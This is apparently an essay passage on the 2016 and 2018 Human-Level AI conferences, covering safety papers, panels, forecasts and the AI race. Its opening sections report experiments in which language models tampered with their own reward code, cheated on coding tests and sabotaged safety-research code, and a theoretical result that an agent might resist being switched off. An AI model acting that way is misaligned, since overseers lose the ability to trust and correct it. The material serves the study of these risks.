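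Experiments on language models have since shown that reward tampering can happen in practice. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code for its own reward, which it had not been trained to alter. It altered the code in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000.

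In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used training tasks closer to ordinary practice. They taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also started to behave badly in other situations, including by sabotaging code for safety research. Cheating on tests differs from rewriting the reward function, but the incentive is the same.

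These experiments support the worry behind the 2016 papers more than they test the proposed solutions. The theorems apply to an agent that calculates the value of each action with an explicit formula that a designer can choose. A language model has no such formula. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, and any goals the model develops as a result are hard to identify.

### Death as missing probability

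In the third paper from Hutter's group, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) considered what death means for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Some of the explanations that AIXI weighs are programs that eventually stop producing output, so the probabilities it gives to the next observation can add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will never observe anything again.

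They proved that this is equivalent to adding a death state that the agent can never leave and where its reward is always 0. The agent behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody wrote that number into its design. An agent can thus take account of its own death without any explicit idea of it, so its designers might not find one by inspecting the agent.

This means that subtracting the same amount from every reward can change which option the agent prefers. In another invented example, the agent has a single step and two options. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5 for certain. The dangerous option gives the same reward but has a 50 per cent chance of death, so it is worth 0.25, and the agent prefers the safe one. If every reward is reduced by 1, the safe option is worth −0.5 and the dangerous one −0.25, so the agent prefers the dangerous one. If the probabilities added up to 1, the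 reduction would lower the value of both options equally and the preference would not change.

An agent whose rewards are all positive will therefore tend to try to stay alive, and one whose rewards are all negative will seek death. Neither is obviously safe, since the first agent might resist being switched off, and the second would be of little use and might do damage in the process of dying. A designer who treated rewards and penalties as interchangeable could produce either behavior by accident. Martin and colleagues also proved that the agent grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives, which would be dangerous if it faced a rare but constant hazard.

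The interpretation of the missing probability is still under discussion. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wider range of utility functions and offers another reading, in which the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next. On that reading, an agent needs a different rule for averaging over possible futures, taken from imprecise probability theory. The attraction to death in the 2016 paper would then depend partly on how one interprets the missing probability, and not only on the nature of intelligent agents.

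### Uncertainty about mathematics, and containment

MIRI's paper, "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test", by Scott Garrabrant and six co-authors, was about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that one lacks the time to check. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of what it knows, so it does not help a program that has to reason about what another program, or a later version of itself, will do. The test is named after Benford's law, according to which about 30 per cent of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1. A reasoner that cannot calculate whether some enormous power of 3 begins with a 1 should therefore assign that a probability of about 30 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm whose probabilities approach the right frequency for any sequence of statements that looks random in this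 way. MIRI researchers published a much more general method, logical induction, two months after the conference.

The fourth safety paper under the narrow rule, "The AGI Containment Problem" by James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, dealt with how researchers could test an AGI without letting it cause harm outside the test.

Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) presented *AGI Safety Literature Review* at that year's IJCAI. The paper surveys the problems that researchers had identified in AGI safety, the proposed solutions and the state of public policy.

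### Moral machines at BICA

The approach at BICA was to build ethics into a cognitive architecture. David Kelley spoke on Sunday afternoon about a "seed" motivational system, intended to be safe and moral and to grow from a small beginning. BICA's programme still has a note that the abstract will follow shortly. The machine's name in the title is "50PH14", which is "Sophia" with digits for some letters. Sophia is also the name of a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics.

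The published version is *Implementing a Seed Safe/Moral Motivational System with the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM)* (2016), by Mark Waser and Kelley. ICOM is an architecture in which simulated emotions guide the system's decisions. Waser and Kelley thought that how machines decide what to do would be critical for humanity's future, and they wanted a machine inclined to help people.

Waser and Kelley's moral seed is supposed to develop, whereas the realistic agent in the prize-winning paper protects the goal it starts with. The two are compatible only if the initial goal already includes instructions for how to learn and improve, and those instructions are hard to write correctly. Waser and Kelley aimed to build a working system, but they had nothing comparable to a proof that its values would develop in the right direction.

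Ethics also came up in another BICA talk, on the video-game test of whether a player prefers an artificial partner to a human one. According to BICA, the artificial characters would reason with ethical norms and moral schemas so that their behaviour seemed human. The test measures whether people trust a character, which they could do even if the character were untrustworthy.

### The symposium on the future of mind

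Wider questions about AGI and society came up mainly at the symposium that Keller and Goertzel held after HLAI, on Wednesday 20 July. Gary's Guide advertised it as free and open to the public. Goertzel's workshop on such questions in Berlin had been part of the AGI conference, but the New York symposium was held on a separate day, so people who came only for HLAI could easily miss it.

The *Future of Mind* page from Parsons, the university's design school, lists five sessions, on the future of the individual, the economics of intelligence, the ethics of an "emerging global brain", collective intelligence in politics and culture, and "Mind Beyond Mind", which included aesthetics and biological networks. Each panellist gave a five-minute talk before a discussion with the audience. The ethics panel consisted of David Weinbaum, who had a paper at AGI-16, the philosopher Nick Land, and Hibbard,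 whose 2012 result Everitt and colleagues had just improved on. Their topics included non-human forms of intelligence, blockchain and "the absolute limits of the human", so the session had little in common with the safety papers.

The best-reported exchange was about whether an AGI should have emotions. According to Dambrot, Amy Li, the founder of a dance-therapy company, argued that it should because an emotional machine would understand people better. Goertzel replied that it was "not obvious that you want AGIs to have human-like emotions". Natasha Vita-More, who chaired Humanity+, agreed with him and gave anger and jealousy as examples of emotions that would do nobody any good. She also urged the audience to get involved in legislation. Li's argument does not quite show that an AGI needs emotions, since a machine could learn to recognise jealousy without feeling it. But some researchers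 at HLAI were already working on the kind of emotional machine that Goertzel and Vita-More had doubts about. Waser and Kelley's design relied on emotions to make a machine moral, and Pei Wang and two colleagues had a paper at AGI-16 on the emotional mechanisms in NARS.

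## How the 2018 meeting in Prague differed

The public discussion of AGI and society took place the day after HLAI in New York, but was part of the conference in Prague. GoodAI, a Prague company that researches general AI, was the local host of the second HLAI, which ran from 22 to 25 August 2018. Marek Rosa founded the company and funded it with money from his video games. According to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*, the company ran the meeting on a non-profit basis and organised a public "Future of AI" track and two panels.

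The people in charge of the research sessions had hardly changed. Besold was general chair again, and Goertzel, Samsonovich and d'Avila Garcez chaired AGI-18, BICA 2018 and NeSy'18 respectively. In *Call for Papers for AGI'18, BICA'18, and NeSy'18* (2018), Besold wrote that HLAI would "(again)" combine these three and did not mention AIC. AIC had been a workshop of BICA in New York, so its absence mattered less than the drop from four events to three suggests. BICA Society's *BICA 2018* (2018) lists Antonio Lieto, one of AIC's organisers, among the confirmed speakers.

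The events were also more closely joined. In New York, people registered with one of the member events, but in Prague a single fee of 450 euros plus tax covered all of them and included meals. Each event still chose its own papers. Technický týdeník, a Czech technical weekly, listed three venues: the mechanical engineering faculty of the Czech Technical University, the National Technical Library and the Hybernia Theatre. The expert sessions ran from Wednesday to Friday, and the public ones on Friday and Saturday.

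GoodAI, the host, gives the attendance as over 500, with more than 40 expert speakers, but its figures do not separate researchers from people who came for the public track. The research side may not have grown. AGI-18 received 52 submissions, according to its publisher, Springer, compared with 67 in 2016.

Some of the research continued work from New York. Jordi Bieger, whose doctoral proposal there was about how to teach an AI, returned with a paper on analysing tasks for machines that learn cumulatively. Luciano Serafini, co-inventor of Logic Tensor Networks, was a keynote speaker at NeSy. The AGI Conference schedule lists a panel on machine consciousness, which replaced a cancelled workshop on AI in space.

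Doubts about deep learning persisted. Gordon Worley, a safety researcher who attended, reported that nearly everyone thought its current form lacked some key ingredients for AGI. *Summary of Dileep George's Keynote Speech* describes one proposed remedy, a pair of brain-inspired networks that George, of the AI company Vicarious, presented as steps towards AGI. He defined intelligence as the ability to model the world and act purposefully on that model.

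### The contest on the AI race

The panel on the AI race grew out of a contest. In an AI race, companies or countries compete to be the first to build a powerful system. Rosa (2018) warned in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that developers might neglect safety to finish sooner, and that a small group might keep the benefits for itself. GoodAI held a workshop on the subject in May 2017 and invited the public to propose solutions in January 2018.

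By the May deadline, 194 people from 41 countries had registered and GoodAI had received 59 submissions. Rosa judged the shortlist with four others, including Roman Yampolskiy, who had co-written the AGI-16 paper on containment, and Virginia Dignum of TU Delft. They scored each entry from 0 to 3 on likely impact, feasibility, acceptability to the parties involved, ethics and novelty. Three winners received $3,000 each and three runners-up received $2,000 each.

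GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* lists the prize-winning entries. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified possible global solutions to the AI safety problem, and Ehrik Aldana offered a theory of international coordination. The third top prize went to Kesavan Athimoolam. Among the runners-up, Worley argued for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho wanted a guild of AI engineers. David Klimek proposed a framework for managing the risks.

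The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Their criteria may have made such a solution hard to find, because the leaders of a race have good reason to reject any rule strict enough to slow it.

Five of the prize-winners came to Prague for the panel on Friday 24 August. GoodAI lists nine other speakers:

- Yampolskiy and Dignum, two of the judges
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk
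- Irakli Beridze of the United Nations crime and justice institute UNICRI
- Hava Siegelmann of the US defence research agency DARPA
- Tak Lo of the investment firm Zeroth.ai
- Alison Lowndes of the chipmaker NVIDIA
- Yolanda Lannquist of The Future Society
- Tyson Barker of the Aspen Institute Germany

In Hokkaido University's *AGI 2018* (2018), an editor of the AGI-18 volume called it "the biggest panel ever". He also noted that head-hunters kept approaching his PhD student during the coffee breaks.

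### Should researchers publish a dangerous discovery?

Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* reports the panel's answers to an audience question about whether a scientist who has worked out how to build an AGI should publish if the system is evil or useful only for harm.

Siegelmann favored publishing the system because other people might find good uses for it. The questioner then stipulated that no good could come of it. Beridze and Ó hÉigeartaigh opposed publication. Turchin compared the system to a grenade, which one should keep from a child but might give to a trained soldier. Lo offered to buy it, probably as a joke.

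The questioner's stipulation made the answer easy, since secrecy would have no downside. Real cases are harder because a researcher cannot know in advance what an idea will lead to. Worley described one such case from the conference in his *HLAI 2018 Field Report* (2018). A man who had learned that Worley worked on safety asked him what to do with an idea that might take AI in a dangerous direction. Worley suggested contacting MIRI. He then proposed that MIRI or a similar institute become a "sink" for dangerous ideas, where researchers could take them by default.

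A commenter objected that it was unclear what would count as dangerous, since almost all AI research advances general AI more than safety. Worley answered that he meant only ideas that researchers themselves considered dangerous. This makes the scheme workable but limits its value, because people who wrongly think their work is harmless would never use it. When another commenter asked what would happen after a researcher got in touch, Worley was not sure.

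He had also talked to many researchers about why they did not work on safety. He thought most of them believed that AGI called for no more caution than other kinds of engineering, which he attributed to a lack of reflection and a reluctance to give up their life's work. This was one safety advocate's impression, and a more charitable explanation is that the researchers thought AGI was still far off and could reasonably have felt that ordinary caution was enough for now. Worley himself was relieved to find AGI further off than the success of deep learning had made it seem.

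Rosa replied in the comments that many AGI researchers did partly or completely ignore safety. In his experience, most had simply not spent enough time on it and changed their minds once they learned more.

### Who would pay for AGI?

GoodAI's other panel was about investment and innovation policy. Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest* explains why venture capitalists preferred start-ups that used AI on a particular problem or owned a valuable set of data. Venture capitalists want their money back, with a profit, within five to ten years, and AGI was too distant and uncertain for that. Lo liked general AI "as an intellectual, but as an investor not as much".

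The panellists therefore wanted governments to pay for the early research. Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe compared investors to sheep and expected them to follow once someone else made the first big move. Nobody had a concrete plan for how governments should do this. Some panellists suggested giving the public money to private managers like themselves, which would have benefited them.

Their prediction about private money was wrong. Private companies have since built the leading general-purpose AI systems, mainly with private capital. These systems were worth selling long before they could do everything a person can, so investors did not have to wait for AGI to see revenue.

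### Is it more dangerous to build AGI or not to?

On Saturday, Tomas Mikolov of Facebook AI Research argued that failing to achieve advanced AI might be the greater danger. He said people are bad at predicting what will happen in 20 or 30 years and had damaged the environment as a result. A much more intelligent machine, he said, could help avoid future disasters in "some sort of symbiotic relationship" with us. Futurism's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Could Run The World Better Than Humans Ever Could* notes that many other speakers were more worried, mostly about people misusing AI. Most panellists wanted international agreements and regulators in place before anybody needed them.

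Jan Romportl of the Czech company AI Startup Incubator, a guest at the conference, had made a similar case to Czech journalists beforehand but was franker about the risk. He said intelligence and values were completely independent, so nobody could guarantee that a general AI would be friendly. He still thought the risk worth taking, as AGI might be humanity's only way to solve problems that threatened its existence. If Romportl is right about values, Mikolov's conclusion does not follow from superior foresight alone, because a machine could predict disasters perfectly without acting to prevent them.

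Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, told Velinger that isolated test environments and emergency shutdown buttons were useful, but that teaching an AI human values mattered more (*Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*, 2018). Her example was a robot that should not break through a wall to fetch something from the next room.

A photograph in Rosa's *Reflections on the Human-Level AI Conference 2018* (2018) shows an AI safety panel on stage beside Besold and the GoodAI team at the close of the conference. Rosa does not name the panelists or describe what they argued in the post.

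### How soon did people expect human-level AI?

GoodAI and Goertzel's company SingularityNET polled the attendees. The World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) reports that 37 per cent of respondents expected human-level AI within ten years, another 28 per cent expected it within 20, and 2 per cent thought it would never arrive. According to Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018), 59 per cent named military applications as a threat and 39 per cent named surveillance. Neither article gives the number of respondents.

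The speakers disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive. Beridze saw no sign that it was near and thought it might never come, while Ó hÉigeartaigh said it might be possible within 50 years. In a light-hearted round of guesses on the last day, Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs said "between 20 and 2,000 years". Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday, and joked that he would delay AGI until then for the party. He had also said seriously that human-level AI was less than ten years away. His birthday is now days away, and AI systems do expert work in mathematics and programming but do not yet match people across the whole range of human tasks.

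Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) conducted a more careful survey, reported in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They approached randomly selected attendees of HLAI and of two much larger conferences held in Stockholm that summer, ICML (on machine learning) and IJCAI. They received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from HLAI. They avoided terms such as AGI and asked about "human tasks", meaning everything that people are currently paid to do. Respondents estimated the number of years until there was a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that AI could do a certain share of these tasks at least as well as a typical person.

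The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5 per cent of the tasks and expected 60 per cent in ten years. The median forecast gave AI a 50 per cent chance of being able to do 90 per cent of the tasks in 25 years, and 99 per cent of them in 50 years. Fifteen people gave at least one answer that the researchers interpreted as "never".

HLAI attendees expected all of this sooner. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fitted a regression to the logarithm of each person's 50 per cent forecast, controlling for job, region and gender. For a single system able to do 99 per cent of human tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI was −0.774. If they used natural logarithms, this multiplies the forecast by e^−0.774, or about 0.46, so if someone at ICML or IJCAI said 60 years, a comparable person at HLAI would have said about 28.

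They also reported that HLAI attendees were less uncertain, as measured by the gap in years between a person's 10 and 90 per cent forecasts. However, the coefficient for that gap was −0.758, so the gap shrank in almost the same proportion as the forecast itself. HLAI attendees were about as unsure as anyone else, relative to the length of time they had in mind.

The survey also does not show that they knew more, since people who think human-level AI is achievable are more likely to attend a conference about building it.

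Forecasts have since become shorter. According to AI Impacts, which collects such surveys, the 2018 respondents saw an even chance of human-level AI by 2074, while respondents to a 2023 survey saw an even chance by 2047. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that the later survey included 2,778 AI authors. The two surveys worded the question differently, which may explain part of the 27-year gap.

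### Fewer papers on safety

Safety became more prominent on stage but almost disappeared from the AGI papers. Judged by title, only one of the 29 AGI-18 papers would count as a safety paper under the narrow rule used for 2016, compared with four of 36 that year. It was "Hybrid Strategies Towards Safe 'Self-Aware' Superintelligent Systems" by Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester. A broader rule that included ethics would add Andrej Dameski's ethical framework for AI entities. Both papers were posters, so none of the 19 talks was about safety.

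dblp's *11th AGI 2018* shows that the editors arranged the proceedings alphabetically, which puts Aliman and Kester's paper first. None of the four awards listed in the AGI conference's *Prizes* went to a safety paper. The prize for best AGI paper went to one on computer vision.

Most of the fall is due to Marcus Hutter's group, which had written three of the four safety papers in 2016 and had none at AGI-18. The group was still interested in safety, since Everitt, Lea and Hutter presented their review of AGI safety at IJCAI the month before. Because one group's choice of conference can change the count so much, the figures are weak evidence of how much AGI researchers in general cared about safety.

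### The two meetings compared

| | New York, 2016 | Prague, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The New School, a university | GoodAI, a company |
| Member events | AGI, BICA, NeSy, AIC | AGI, BICA, NeSy |
| Attendance | No figure found | Over 500, according to GoodAI |
| Registration | Through a member event | One fee for everything |
| Keynotes | Marcus, Aha, Grossberg, Laird | Goertzel, George, Mikolov and others |
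| Public sessions | None in the timetables; separate symposium the next day | Future of AI track; panels on investment and the AI race |
| Safety papers at AGI | 4 of 36 | 1 of 29 |
| Safety on the joint programme | No session title mentions it | AI race panel; AI safety panel |

The change was probably due mostly to the host, GoodAI, which organised the public track and the two panels and had been working on the AI race for more than a year. If growing public concern had been the main cause, one might also expect more safety papers. But GoodAI was also influenced by that concern, and by 2018 safety researchers had other places to present their work, so the number of papers is imperfect evidence.

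The public track also gave GoodAI publicity in its home city, and SingularityNET, which was both a sponsor and a co-organiser of the poll, used the results to promote its work on AGI. These benefits do not make the safety discussions insincere. Rosa said openly that many of his fellow researchers ignored safety, even though this reflected poorly on the conference he had just hosted.

It is harder to judge whether attitudes had changed since New York, because there is no account of the 2016 meeting like Worley's, in which somebody asked attendees one by one about safety.

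### After Prague

Worley hoped to see progress on his proposals by the time he attended "HLAI 2020", so he evidently expected the meeting to continue every two years. There was no third HLAI, and there is no known published plan for one. The Covid pandemic would have disrupted a meeting in 2020, but there is no sign that anybody had started to organise one.

The AGI series continued without the joint conference. The eighteenth AGI conference was in Reykjavik from 10 to 13 August 2025. dblp's *18th AGI 2025* covers the second volume of its proceedings, whereas the proceedings filled only one volume in both HLAI years. The papers include one on detecting intentions in dialogue, co-written by Alexei Samsonovich, who had chaired BICA in Prague.
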